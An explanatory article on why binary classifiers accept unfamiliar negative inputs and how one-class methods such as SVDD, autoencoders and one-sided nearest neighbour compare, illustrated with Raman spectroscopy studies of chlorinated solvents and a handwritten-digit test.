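# How binary classifiers fail on negative inputs unlike their training data, and whether one-class classifiers do better

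## What binary and one-class classifiers learn, and how accuracy is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes by a rule it has learned from examples. Many practical tasks have just two classes. The target class (or positive class) is a definite kind of thing, such as spectra that contain a chlorinated solvent, recordings of a human voice, or pictures of fruit. The negative class is everything else. A binary classifier learns from labelled examples of both classes. A one-class classifier learns from the target class alone, or nearly alone, and rejects whatever does not resemble it. The choice between them matters most for kinds of input that nobody thought to include among the negative examples. A binary classifier may accept such an input with high confidence. People often use one-class classifiers because they expect them to reject it, which they sometimes do, though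 with drawbacks, but they can also accept it.

In *One-Class Classification*, a review of the field, Khan and Madden (2013) give the example of a fruit-and-vegetable classifier that receives a cat and can only return one of two wrong answers. If the task is just to recognise fruit, "vegetable" can count as "not fruit", so a classifier that gives that answer is right about the cat, but only by luck, since no training example had any bearing on cats. Adding cats to the training data fixes the errors on cats, but it may or may not help with shoes and umbrellas, and the list of things that are not fruit is endless. Machine monitoring has the same problem. Tax points out in his doctoral thesis, *One-class classification* (2001), that readings from a healthy machine are easy to collect, but a full set of fault readings would require wrecking the machine in every possible way.

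### Negative outliers

The training distribution is the statistical source of the training examples, and the test distribution is the source of the inputs that the classifier meets afterwards. The usual theory assumes that they are the same. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. A negative outlier is a test input that belongs to the negative class but is unlike the negative examples in the training set. The cat is one. A new carrot is not, provided the training set had carrots in it. (Tax uses "outlier" more broadly, for anything outside the target class, carrots included.)

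Concept drift is a related but different problem in which the source of the data, or the meaning of the labels, changes over time. For example, growers bring out a new apple, or the shop decides that tomatoes count as fruit. Drift can make a classifier wrong about its own target class, whereas a negative outlier leaves the target class unchanged. Unlike the cat, an adversarial input has been altered on purpose, often very slightly, by someone searching for a change that flips the classifier's answer. These categories can overlap. When a new speech synthesiser comes out, the negative class has drifted, and its recordings are also negative outliers for any detector that predates it.

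### What a binary classifier minimises

To train a binary classifier is to choose the parameters w of a function f so that it makes few errors on a labelled sample. In Tax's notation, with N examples xᵢ and labels yᵢ equal to +1 or −1, the quantity to minimise is

E(w) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ε(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

where ε is the penalty for one example, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Every term in the sum belongs to a training example. Open space, the part of the input space far from all of them, contributes no term, so f can take any value there without raising E. Something still has to determine that value. In practice it is the type of function the engineer chose, plus whatever penalty on complexity the engineer added, usually one that favours smooth functions. Neither carries any information about cats.

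Tax illustrates the point by plotting apples and pears using two measurements per fruit. A line separates the two classes without error, but an odd apple in a far corner falls on the pear side, so the classifier labels it a pear. A one-class classifier can treat ordinary apples and pears as a single target class and detect anything else. It draws a closed curve around the ordinary fruit, which leaves the odd apple outside. Tax also notes that neural networks tend to give high-confidence outputs for inputs far from the training set, which is related to their open boundaries.

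### What a one-class classifier encloses

A one-class classifier makes an error when it rejects a target or accepts a negative. Target examples can be used to estimate how often it rejects targets, but not how often it accepts negatives. Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, say that estimating the second rate requires assumptions about the negatives. The same problem affects training, because a method that minimised only the number of rejected targets would accept everything.

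In place of a sample of negatives, Tax assumes that negatives are spread evenly over the region around the targets. The expected number of accepted negatives is then proportional to the volume inside the boundary, so the method should make that volume small while keeping most targets inside. A one-class classifier therefore still relies on a guess about where negatives lie. If the real negatives cluster close to one side of the target class, a different boundary would do better, but nobody can check this without example negatives.

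Support vector data description (SVDD), the method that Tax and Duin introduced, applies the idea with a sphere. Write a for its centre and r for its radius. The method solves

minimise r² + C · Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ r² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training example i

and accepts a new input z if ‖z − a‖² ≤ r². The slack ξᵢ lets example i lie outside the sphere, and C sets the price of doing so. With C at 1 or more, the sphere takes in every training example, including any freak measurement that inflates it. A lower C lets the sphere shrink and leave a few out. The solution can leave at most 1/C examples outside, so with 200 examples and C = 0.1 the limit is 10 of them, or 5%.

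Only the support vectors, the examples on or outside the surface, fix the position and size of the sphere. Tax and Duin use this to estimate error with almost no extra computation. Removing any other example and retraining leaves the sphere unchanged, but removing a support vector can shrink the sphere so that it excludes that example. The share of support vectors in the training set is therefore an estimate of the share of new targets that the method will reject. Real data seldom fill a sphere, so SVDD normally works in a higher-dimensional space, which it reaches through a kernel function (a formula that gives inner products in that space). With the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²), a small width s makes the boundary closely follow individual examples, and a very large s gives the plain sphere again.

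*Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999) proposed the one-class support vector machine, which replaces the sphere with a flat surface. This surface separates the training examples from the origin by the widest possible margin, and a preset number ν limits the fraction of examples that may fall on the wrong side. With a Gaussian kernel, every example lies at distance 1 from the origin in the larger space, and Tax shows that the sphere and flat-surface methods then have the same solution.

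Tax expects an ordinary binary classifier to be more accurate than SVDD whenever both classes have large, representative samples, because SVDD must close its boundary even when the data don't require it. His results on sonar data, with 60 measurements per object, support this. A binary support vector classifier mislabelled 11.5% of the test objects, while SVDD mislabelled 40.3% with one class as its target and 30.7% with the other. Tax also tried a version of SVDD that keeps known negatives outside the sphere. This cut the error on one class of a glass data set from 28.6% to 11.7%, but on the harder sonar task the error rose slightly, from 40.3% to 42.8%.

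Autoencoders lead to a one-class rule by a different route. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restriction, usually a narrow layer. (Tax calls the version with a narrow layer a diabolo network.) Engineers train it on target examples only, so as to minimise the average reconstruction error

e(x) = ‖g(x) − x‖²

where g(x) is the network's output. They then choose a threshold θ, for instance the value that 95% of target examples stay below, preferably examples that they kept out of training. The rule accepts an input if e(x) ≤ θ and rejects it otherwise.

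An autoencoder's narrow layer has room only for the ways in which targets differ from one another, so the network should reproduce targets well and other inputs badly. Tax presents this as a hope, and it depends on the width of the layer. If the layer has as many dimensions as the surface on which the targets lie, the network can reject inputs off that surface. If the layer is as wide as the input, Tax expects the network not to distinguish targets from other inputs at all. The training objective has no term for non-targets, just as a binary classifier's objective has none for unfamiliar negatives. Unlike a sphere, an autoencoder is not guaranteed to form a closed boundary around the targets.

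In an early comparison on text, *One-Class SVMs for Document Classification* found that the one-class support vector machine did better than every other one-class method tested except a bottleneck network, which did about as well or occasionally better. The support vector machine was quite sensitive to the choice of kernel and to how the experimenters turned documents into numbers.

Khan and Madden trace the term "one-class classification" to work that Moya and colleagues published in 1993, but Moya was using it by 1989, in *One-class generalization in second-order backpropagation networks for image classification*. Khan and Madden also note that Minter used the term "single-class classification" in 1975. Much of the same research is called novelty detection, outlier detection or concept learning.

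### Accuracy depends on the outlier share

Suppose that a fraction π of the test inputs are negative outliers. Call π the outlier share. Let A be the classifier's accuracy on the remaining, in-distribution inputs, and let R be the outlier rejection rate, the fraction of negative outliers that it correctly labels negative. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two:

accuracy(π) = (1 − π)·A + π·R

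A binary classifier with A = 0.95 and R = 0.10 has an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61 on a test set in which π = 0.4. The same classifier has an accuracy of 0.95 on a test set without outliers.

The formula can also be written as A + π·(R − A), a straight line in π. As outliers become more common, accuracy falls if R is below A and rises if R is above A. One would expect accuracy to rise for a strict one-class classifier that makes a fair number of mistakes on familiar inputs but rejects nearly everything strange. Here is the binary classifier beside an invented one-class classifier with A = 0.85 and R = 0.95.

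| Outlier share π | Binary (A = 0.95, R = 0.10) | One-class (A = 0.85, R = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.865 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

The lines cross where π equals the binary classifier's lead on familiar inputs divided by the sum of that lead and the one-class classifier's lead on outliers, which is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.85), or about 0.105. The binary classifier is more accurate below that share, and the one-class classifier is more accurate above it. An experimenter can make either one score higher by choosing the share of outliers in the test set, so an accuracy figure means little without π. Khan and Madden similarly warn that accuracy can mislead when the test set lacks a reasonable proportion of outliers.

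Even when π is stated, A and R can be misleading. R depends on both the classifier and the outliers used to test it, so a fruit detector that rejects every cat may accept most mushrooms. A combines results on the targets and the familiar negatives. A useless classifier that rejects every input has a perfect R of 1, and if familiar negatives make up 80% of the in-distribution test inputs, it also has an A of 0.8.

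Most classifiers compute a score before they give a label, and two common measures of accuracy use this score. For an autoencoder, the score is the reconstruction error with its sign reversed. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the fraction of targets accepted against the fraction of negatives accepted as the score threshold changes. The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen target input scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and chance is 0.5. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the fraction of targets rejected equals the fraction of negatives accepted. Lower is better, and chance is 50%.

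The AUROC and the equal error rate do not change with the ratio of targets to negatives, which is an advantage over accuracy. But both change with the kinds of negatives in the test set, and neither depends on the threshold the operator chose. Suppose that targets score above 0.9 and familiar negatives below 0.3, and that the operator, who has only these scores, sets the threshold at 0.5. If outliers then score between 0.6 and 0.8, the classifier accepts all of them and R is 0, even though the AUROC for targets against outliers is a perfect 1 and the equal error rate is 0.

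## Chlorinated solvents, 2009: two-class and one-sided nearest neighbours

Chemistry laboratories must transport and dispose of waste solvents differently depending on whether they are chlorinated. They usually rely on the label on the bottle, but people sometimes mislabel or contaminate bottles, so an instrument that checks the contents would help. Training a classifier for this check is difficult because a mislabelled bottle can hold anything. *Analysis of the Effect of Unexpected Outliers in the Classification of Spectroscopy Data* (Glavin and Madden, 2018), first presented at an Irish conference in 2009, measures how the errors of three classifiers change when substances of a new kind appear in the test set.

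The data came from a Raman spectrometer, which shines a laser on a sample and records how the frequency of the scattered light shifts. Different molecules shift the light differently, so the resulting spectrum can be used to identify them. The main data set had 230 spectra made from 25 solvents, 30 of them from pure samples and 200 from mixtures of two to five solvents. The main task was to distinguish the 154 spectra of samples containing a chlorinated solvent from the 76 of samples without one. Three further tasks were each to detect one chlorinated solvent (chloroform, dichloromethane or trichloroethane).

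For outliers, Glavin and Madden took 48 more spectra of laboratory chemicals such as sucrose, sorbitol, sodium chloride, acetic acid and quinine. None of these chemicals is a chlorinated solvent or one of the 25 solvents, so every outlier is a negative in all four tasks. They split the main data at random ten times, with 67% for training and 33% for testing, and measured each classifier's error on the test spectra alone and again with all 48 outliers added.

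Two of the three classifiers were binary. One was a support vector machine, which draws a flat boundary between the classes under its software's default settings. The other was an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the majority label of the one, two or three training spectra closest to it, however far away they are. The third classifier was a one-class version of nearest neighbour, which the paper calls "one-sided".

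### The one-sided nearest-neighbour rule

The one-sided rule stores only targets. It checks whether a new input lies about as close to the targets as they lie to one another:

1. Find the m targets nearest to the input and average their distances from it. This average is D1.
2. For each of those m targets, find its own k nearest neighbours among the other targets, and average all of these distances. This average is D2.
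3. Reject the input if D1/D2 is greater than a threshold θ, and accept it if the ratio is smaller.

With m = k = 2 and θ = 1.5, an input whose two nearest targets are 0.30 and 0.34 away has D1 = 0.32. If the first target has neighbours at 0.08 and 0.12, and the second at 0.09 and 0.11, then D2 is 0.10. The ratio D1/D2 is 3.2, which is above θ, so the rule rejects the input. It would accept an input near the same two targets with D1 = 0.12, because the ratio would be 1.2. It would also accept an input with D1 = 0.32 in a sparser region where D2 is 0.25, because the ratio would be 1.28. The rule therefore accepts inputs at greater distances from the targets where the targets are more spread out.

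With ordinary straight-line distance, the boundary is also closed. As an input moves away from all the targets, D1 keeps growing, but D2 can't exceed the largest distance between two targets, so the ratio must eventually pass θ. (Glavin and Madden used cosine similarity instead, which compares the shapes of two spectra and ignores their overall height.)

However, the rule can wrongly accept samples near an isolated target. With m = k = 1, a target whose nearest neighbour is 0.5 away gives D2 = 0.5, so the rule accepts any sample within 0.75 of that target if no other target is closer. Khan and Ahmad (2016) warn in *Relationship between Variants of One-Class Nearest Neighbours and Creating their Accurate Ensembles* that noisy target data can lead these methods to accept outliers.

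Khan and Ahmad also trace the rule's origins. Tax's version used one neighbour at each step. Munroe and Madden, who wanted to recognise car models from photographs, kept the single nearest target but averaged the distances to several of its neighbours. Khan and Ahmad give the general form and work out the effects of changing k and m. A target's second neighbour is at least as far away as its first, so raising k can only increase D2, which has the same effect as a higher threshold. By the same argument, raising m increases D1 and makes the rule stricter, although they state the reverse at one point. When both k and m are large, the two effects tend to cancel.

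Choosing the settings is hard without negatives. Khan and Ahmad remove the targets that lie unusually far from the centre of the class and use them as stand-in negatives. Glavin and Madden instead picked the settings with the lowest estimated error on the training data, trying 1 and 2 for both m and k, and 1, 1.5 and 2 for θ. Their training sets included spectra without the target solvent, so these negatives probably helped to choose the threshold, even though the rule measures distances only to targets.

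### Error rates with and without the outliers

Each pair of figures gives the average error, in per cent, before and after Glavin and Madden added the 48 outliers.

| Task | Share of targets | Two-class support vector machine | Two-class nearest neighbour | One-sided nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinated or not | 67% | 4.67 → 38.24 | 6.49 → 35.36 | 10.90 → 11.04 |
| Chloroform | 34% | 11.68 → 37.20 | 22.59 → 39.44 | 26.10 → 18.32 |
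| Dichloromethane | 26% | 8.70 → 11.68 | 11.94 → 16.24 | 12.98 → 9.36 |
| Trichloroethane | 34% | 11.03 → 30.08 | 23.24 → 25.68 | 20.77 → 21.04 |

On familiar spectra, the support vector machine had the lowest error in every task. The one-sided rule had the highest error in three of the four tasks, and in the fourth, trichloroethane, it did slightly better than two-class nearest neighbour. With the outliers present, the one-sided rule had the lowest error in every task.

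The paper does not report how many outliers each method accepted, but simple arithmetic gives an estimate. A third of 230 is about 76 test spectra, and the outliers bring the total to 124. For "chlorinated or not", the support vector machine's error of 4.67% on 76 spectra is about 3.5 mistakes, and 38.24% of 124 is about 47.4. The familiar spectra are the same both times, so the outliers must account for the difference, which is about 44 of the 48. In terms of the accuracy formula, π is 48/124 or 0.39, A is 0.953 and R comes out at only 0.09. The same calculation for the other methods and tasks gives these approximate numbers of accepted outliers, out of 48:

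| Task | Two-class support vector machine | Two-class nearest neighbour | One-sided nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinated or not | 44 | 39 | 5 or 6 |
| Chloroform | 37 | 32 | 3 |
| Dichloromethane | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| Trichloroethane | 29 | 14 | 10 |

A binary classifier that correctly classifies about 95% of familiar spectra thus labels nine out of ten sugars, salts and acids as chlorinated solvents. The one-sided rule rejects nearly nine out of ten of them, but makes about six more mistakes per hundred familiar spectra. On these figures, the two methods have the same overall error rate when outliers make up 0.062/(0.062 + 0.801), or about 7%, of the spectra, which is roughly six outliers added to a test set of 76. The equivalent share for the one-sided rule and two-class nearest neighbour is about 6%.

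These break-even shares are rough. Glavin and Madden say they were comparing each method's results before and after adding the outliers, not one method with another, and they tried few settings for each. The one-sided rule's error on familiar spectra also varied between splits, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. Because all ten runs use the same 48 outliers, the published standard deviations reflect variation in how the solvent data were split, but not in the choice of outliers. Sugars and salts may also be easy to reject, and an unfamiliar solvent whose spectrum resembled chloroform's would be a harder test.

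For chloroform and dichloromethane, adding the outliers to the test set lowers the one-sided rule's error rate, though the rule itself is no better. On chloroform, it makes about 20 mistakes on the original 76 spectra and about 23 on all 124. The rate falls because the rule's accuracy on the outliers (R, about 0.94) is higher than its accuracy on the original spectra (A, 0.74). Familiar negatives are harder for the rule because many of them closely resemble the targets. In the chloroform task, for example, a mixture of chloroform and trichloroethane is a target, while pure trichloroethane is a negative.

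Adding negatives also makes any method that tends to reject look better. A classifier that rejected everything would have an error of 34% on the familiar trichloroethane test and 21% once the outliers were added, about the same as the one-sided rule's 21.04%. The one-sided rule does only slightly better than rejecting everything on chloroform (18.32% against 21%), but much better on dichloromethane (9.36% against 16%) and on "chlorinated or not" (11.04% against 41%).

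### Why some tasks suffer more than others

All four tasks use the same spectra and outliers and differ only in their labels, but the support vector machine accepts 44 outliers in one task and 8 in another.

The share of targets in the training data does not fully explain this. If the training spectrum nearest to an outlier were a matter of chance, two-class nearest neighbour would accept outliers in proportion to the number of targets. Of the 48 outliers, it would accept about 32 for "chlorinated or not", 16 for chloroform, 13 for dichloromethane and 16 for trichloroethane. The estimates are 39, 32, 11 and 14. Three are roughly as expected, but the one for chloroform is double the expected number, although chloroform and trichloroethane both have 79 targets. The support vector machine also treats these two tasks differently, accepting 37 outliers in one and 29 in the other.

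For nearest neighbour, a better explanation is where the outliers lie. With a single neighbour, relabelling the data doesn't change which training spectrum is closest to a given outlier. Going by the estimates, then, about four fifths of the sugars, salts and acids seem to lie closest to a spectrum containing some chlorinated solvent, usually chloroform. Dichloromethane does well because few outliers happen to be near it.

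Glavin (2009) later repeated the experiment on a larger scale in his master's thesis, *A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data*. He used 100 random splits instead of ten, gave each method one fixed setting for all four tasks, and added 50 outliers in steps of ten. On "chlorinated or not", the two-class support vector machine's error rose from 5.65% to 27.86%, and two-class nearest neighbour's rose from 7.48% to 25.35%. These increases are smaller than in the earlier paper, probably because outliers made up less of the test set.

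The evidence for this is the thesis's balanced error rate, which averages the error on targets and the error on negatives. With all 50 outliers added, the balanced error equals the plain error for both binary methods on this task. Since these methods make very few errors on targets, the two measures can agree only if the test set has equal numbers of targets and negatives. The described procedure, which tests on a third of the data plus 50 outliers, would give about 51 targets and 75 negatives, making outliers 40% of the test set. The published figures fit a share of about 25%. At that share, the support vector machine would have accepted about 93% of the outliers and nearest neighbour about 78%, close to the paper's 91% and 81%.

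With the same correction, two-class nearest neighbour accepted about 68% of the outliers on chloroform and 26% on trichloroethane, again much as in the paper. The support vector machine's results differed from the paper's. On chloroform its error rose only from 7.26% to 10.81%, compared with a rise from 11.68% to 37.2% in the paper, and on trichloroethane it rose from 6.77% to 25.82%. It accepted about a fifth of the outliers in the chloroform task and more than four fifths in the trichloroethane task, whereas in the paper it accepted a larger share in the chloroform task.

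The share of targets can't explain the reversal, since it was the same in both studies. The known differences are small. The thesis fixed the penalty setting C at 1, while the paper chose among 1, 3 and 5, and the thesis had two more outliers. On familiar spectra, the support vector machine's error is slightly higher in the thesis than in the paper for "chlorinated or not" but clearly lower for all three single solvents, so the studies may also differ in some way that neither text records. Still, we would expect such a reversal if the training data don't constrain the boundary where the outliers lie. A slightly different flat boundary can separate the solvents about equally well and put most of the sugars on the other side.

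### What the one-sided rule misses

The paper combines missed targets with accepted negatives, but the thesis lets us separate them, because the plain error, the balanced error and the share of targets together determine the error on each class. For "chlorinated or not", without outliers, the two-class support vector machine missed about 1% of chlorinated spectra and accepted about 14% of the familiar negatives. The one-sided rule missed about 8% and accepted about 12%.

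Adding outliers doesn't change these miss rates, because outliers are never targets. The one-sided rule's overall error in the thesis fell from 9.47% to 6.88%, but it still missed one chlorinated mixture in twelve. For a waste laboratory this may be the worse mistake, because the mixture would then go to the wrong disposal route. A laboratory that mainly wants to avoid missing chlorinated waste could reasonably prefer the support vector machine even if many of its bottles contained sugars. Neither the overall error rate nor the 7% break-even share accounts for one mistake being worse than the other.

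Glavin's graphs show the one-sided rule overtaking both binary methods after about five outliers. If the outlier shares were equal, the thesis figures would imply that it overtakes the support vector machine after closer to three, or about 4% of the test set. This is reasonably close to the paper's 7%, given how uncertain both numbers are.

### Other one-sided methods and a test on digits

Glavin also tested a one-sided version of k-means, which summarises the targets by a small number of typical points, here 14, and accepts an input if the nearest of them lies within a fixed distance. The method rejected almost every outlier, so its error on "chlorinated or not" fell from 25.17% to 15.65% as Glavin added outliers. Because its initial error was so high, it overtook the binary methods only after between 20 and 30 outliers had been added. On chloroform its error without outliers was 45.60%,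 worse than rejecting every input. Glavin attributes these poor results mainly to using the same setting for every task.

He ran a similar test on handwritten digits to see whether the pattern held outside chemistry. The target was the digit 2, and the only negatives in training were 3s. The outliers were 200 images of the other eight digits.

| Method | Error without outliers | Error with 200 outliers |
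|---|---|---|
| Two-class support vector machine | 1.20% | 17.51% |
| Two-class nearest neighbour | 0.62% | 19.42% |
| One-sided nearest neighbour | 9.21% | 3.89% |
| One-sided k-means | 9.48% | 5.20% |

The binary methods did far better when tested only on 2s and 3s, and the one-sided methods did far better once the other digits were added. The one-sided methods overtook the binary ones at about 50 to 75 outliers, later than they did for the solvents, partly because they started further behind and partly because the binary methods accepted a smaller share of the outliers. That share was between 28% and 45%, depending on the method and on the true size of the test sets, which is again uncertain. The experiment is somewhat artificial, as Glavin acknowledges, because anyone building a real digit classifier could include the other eight digits in training, whereas there is no complete list of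 what a waste bottle might contain.

The one-sided support vector machine did not follow the pattern. Its error on "chlorinated or not" rose from 19.18% to 49.84%, which by the same arithmetic means it accepted about 48 of the 50 outliers. It did at least as badly as its two-class counterpart, and its error on familiar spectra was much higher to begin with. On chloroform its error fell from 32.92% to 22.54%, but this is poor evidence of successful rejection, because its balanced error was already 45.62% before any outliers were added and it was rejecting about 86% of the chloroform spectra.

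Glavin suggests three possible causes: a programming error, data that don't suit the method, or a real weakness to outliers like that of the binary classifiers. He used a single kernel width and a single limit on rejected targets without tuning either, and one-class support vector machines are known to be sensitive to such choices. The chloroform spectra are a subset of the chlorinated ones, yet under the same settings the method rejected 86% of the chloroform spectra and only about 7% of the chlorinated ones. A badly chosen kernel width or a programming error could produce that difference, so the result is weak evidence against one-class support vector machines in general. It does show that training on targets alone gave no protection here. Someone testing only on target spectra would have seen a miss rate of about 7% on "chlorinated or not" and had no sign that the method would accept nearly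 all of the added outliers.

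## Chlorinated solvents, 2020: an autoencoder, a neural network and the two combined

In the 2009 experiment, the binary methods usually did better on solvents, and the one-sided rule did better once the test set included sugars and salts. Houston, Glavin and Madden (2020), in *Robust Classification of High-Dimensional Spectroscopy Data Using Deep Learning and Data Synthesis*, used the same 230 Raman spectra to look for a classifier that does well in both cases. They trained a neural network to tell chlorinated from non-chlorinated samples and an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar ones, then combined the two.

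Houston and colleagues kept a quarter of the spectra for a final test and divided the other 172 into five groups. They trained each model on four of the groups, about 138 spectra, and then tested it on the 34 or 35 spectra in the fifth, 23 of which were chlorinated. Each group was the test group once, and the accuracy figures below are averages over the five. Because a neural network's training depends partly on its random starting values, they trained each network five times for each test group.

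### Accuracy on familiar solvents

| Model | Real spectra only | Real and blended spectra | Blended spectra only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.919 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Support vector machine | 0.930 | 0.936 | 0.924 |
| Fully connected network | 0.930 | not tested | not tested |
| Locally connected network | 0.960 | 0.973 | 0.976 |

The two networks differ only in their first layer. Each spectrum is a list of about 2,470 intensity readings, in order of frequency shift. In the fully connected network, each of the ten nodes in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all the readings, so this layer alone has 24,710 adjustable parameters to fit to about 138 training spectra. The locally connected network divides the spectrum into ten consecutive stretches of 247 readings, each with its own node, so its first layer has 2,480 parameters. Neighbouring readings usually belong to the same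 peak, so it makes sense to combine them first. Both networks then have a layer of five nodes and a single output node.

Both networks classified nearly all their training spectra correctly, but the locally connected one did better on new spectra. It made about 7 mistakes on the 172 spectra, while the fully connected network and the support vector machine each made about 12. The comparison slightly favoured the support vector machine and nearest neighbour, because Houston and colleagues chose the settings for those two methods by accuracy on the same test groups.

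The blended spectra in the table are artificial. The spectrum of a mixture is roughly a weighted sum of the spectra of its parts, so Houston and colleagues took pairs of training spectra A and B from the same class and computed

w·A + (1 − w)·B, with w = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

A blend of two samples from the same class, chlorinated or non-chlorinated, keeps that class's label. Adding 10,000 blends raised the locally connected network's accuracy to 0.973, and training on the blends alone gave a similar 0.976. The other two methods did not improve significantly. Houston and colleagues also tried artificial spectra from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate examples that resemble its training data. These spectra gave the highest single score, 0.980, but only when combined with real spectra, and adding too many reduced the benefit. Houston and colleagues therefore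 used real spectra plus 10,000 blends from then on.

Every blend lies on a straight line between two real spectra of the same class. Blending therefore fills in the region that the solvents' spectra already occupy and gives the network no information about the space outside it.

### Carbohydrates as outliers

Houston and colleagues picked 24 outliers at random from a database of carbohydrate spectra, which included simple sugars and polysaccharides. All of them are negatives. They tested each model on its usual group of 34 or 35 solvent spectra, and again after adding 8, 16 or all 24 carbohydrates. These additions made the outlier share π about 0.19, 0.32 or 0.41.

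Nearest neighbour, the support vector machine and the locally connected network all lost accuracy steeply as carbohydrates were added. Houston and colleagues plot the results but don't tabulate them, and call the effect "extremely detrimental". A network that scored 0.973 on solvents and classified every carbohydrate as positive would fall to about 0.57 with all 24 present. The locally connected network had the highest accuracy on solvents of any model in the comparison and had trained on 10,000 extra spectra, but it was still not robust to the carbohydrates.

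### An autoencoder trained on chlorinated spectra

Houston and colleagues then built a one-class classifier from an autoencoder. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck had proposed this in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (1995), and Japkowicz later called the network an autoassociator. On two of the three real data sets in the 1995 paper, it was more accurate than a neural network trained on both classes, and on the third it was equally accurate.

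The 2020 autoencoder starts with the same layers as the locally connected network, without the output node. Ten nodes each take one stretch of the spectrum as input, and a layer of five nodes combines their outputs. Two fully connected layers must then reconstruct every input from those five numbers, expanding them first to ten and then to a full spectrum.

The training set contained only the chlorinated spectra (about 92). After training, Houston and colleagues used the largest reconstruction error among these spectra as the threshold. In a second version, a denoising autoencoder, they added random noise to each input and measured the error against the clean spectrum. The noise is meant to force the network to learn the main structure of the spectra instead of copying its input. Neither the noise nor adding blended spectra made a clear difference here.

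On the solvents alone, the autoencoder was much less accurate than the binary models, but its accuracy rose as carbohydrates were added to the test set. Houston and colleagues plotted the reconstruction errors from one trained autoencoder to find out why. Non-chlorinated solvents had larger errors than chlorinated ones on average, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. Carbohydrates had far larger errors than either group of solvents.

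The make-up of the samples probably explains much of the overlap. Only 6 of the 154 chlorinated spectra come from pure solvents, and the rest come from mixtures of two, three or four. The data contain just three chlorinated solvents, so every four-solvent mixture includes at least one non-chlorinated solvent, and most of the smaller mixtures presumably do too. An autoencoder that learns to reproduce these mixtures also learns the peaks of many non-chlorinated solvents, so it can reproduce a non-chlorinated mixture fairly well. Such a mixture is negative only because it lacks a chlorinated solvent, and that need not make its spectrum hard to reproduce.

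### How much the threshold contributes

Setting the threshold at the largest training error is lenient, since every training target passes. If new targets had the same distribution of errors as the 92 in training, a new one would have a 1/93 chance, about 1%, of exceeding the threshold. The real probability is likely to be higher, because the network was fitted to those 92 spectra and should reproduce them better than new ones.

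The threshold also depends on a single spectrum, so one contaminated or badly measured training sample could raise it enough that the classifier would accept many negatives. The alternative described earlier, a threshold that 95% of held-out targets stay below, depends much less on any one sample.

Even so, the threshold is probably not the main reason for the poor accuracy on solvents. A lower threshold would reject more non-chlorinated samples, but also more chlorinated ones, which are about twice as common in each test group. It would mostly replace accepted negatives with missed targets. Houston and colleagues concluded from their plot that no threshold would have given good accuracy. The plot shows only one example autoencoder, but their conclusion fits the heavy overlap between the two classes.

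A wide range of thresholds would separate the carbohydrates from the solvents, because the carbohydrates' errors are much larger.

The rise in accuracy is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because a rule that can't tell chlorinated solvents from other solvents could produce a similar rise. If a rule accepted every solvent and rejected every carbohydrate, its accuracy would start at 0.67, the share of chlorinated spectra in the test groups, and rise to about 0.80 once all 24 carbohydrates were present.

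One-class methods don't have to do this badly on the solvents. The one-sided nearest-neighbour rule had an error of about 11% on the same task in 2009, although the training and test sets were different. It may also have benefited from negatives. In chemometrics, the statistical analysis of chemical measurements, a one-class method is "rigorous" if it uses only targets to set its rule and "compliant" if it also uses any available negatives. The autoencoder's threshold was rigorous, while the one-sided rule was closer to compliant.

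### The two-step classifier

The autoencoder was far more accurate at a different task, separating solvents from carbohydrates. For this task, Houston and colleagues retrained it on all the training spectra, chlorinated and non-chlorinated, without labels. Its target class was now every solvent sample like those in the training set, so it no longer had to separate two kinds of mixture with many of the same ingredients. Tax's closed curve around both apples and pears works in the same way.

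They then combined this autoencoder with the locally connected network. For each new spectrum, the two-step classifier works as follows:

1. Pass the spectrum through the autoencoder and measure the reconstruction error.
2. If the error is larger than the largest error in training, label the sample negative and stop.
3. Otherwise, give the spectrum to the locally connected network and use its answer.

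The combined method accepts a sample only if the autoencoder classifies it as familiar and the network classifies it as chlorinated. It rejects every outlier that either part rejects, so its outlier rejection rate R can't be lower than that of either part alone. On familiar solvents, the autoencoder can only change the network's answer from positive to negative. Each change either corrects a false positive or creates a false negative, so adding the autoencoder raises the accuracy A on these solvents only if it corrects more errors than it creates.

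It did in the five test groups. The two-step method was more accurate than the network alone even without any carbohydrates, apparently because the autoencoder flagged some non-chlorinated solvents that the network had misclassified. The gain can't have been large in absolute terms, because the network's accuracy of 0.973 means between four and five mistakes on 172 spectra, and the autoencoder can't correct any that are missed targets. But even a small gain means that the two-step method, unlike the one-sided rule of 2009, was not less accurate than the network on familiar spectra. It beat both the network and the one-class autoencoder at every outlier share tested.

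For the final test, Houston and colleagues trained the method on all 172 training spectra and applied it to the held-out quarter, which had 39 chlorinated samples and 19 others. Accuracy was above 98% whether the test set also included 0, 8, 16 or 24 carbohydrates. With all 24, the test set has 82 spectra, so the method made fewer than two mistakes on average. Even if every mistake was an accepted carbohydrate, the method rejected at least 93% of the carbohydrates.

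The held-out set has only 58 spectra, though, so even a method that classified all of them correctly could have a true error rate of about 5%. The set also tests the method only on new samples of the same 25 solvents.

### Why carbohydrates are an easy test

The 24 carbohydrates belong to a single chemical family, and Houston and colleagues describe them as "quite distinct" from the solvents. The same 24 appeared in every experiment, so only the solvents were new in the final test. As in 2009, an unfamiliar solvent would be a harder test, and a mislabelled waste bottle is more likely to contain one than a carbohydrate.

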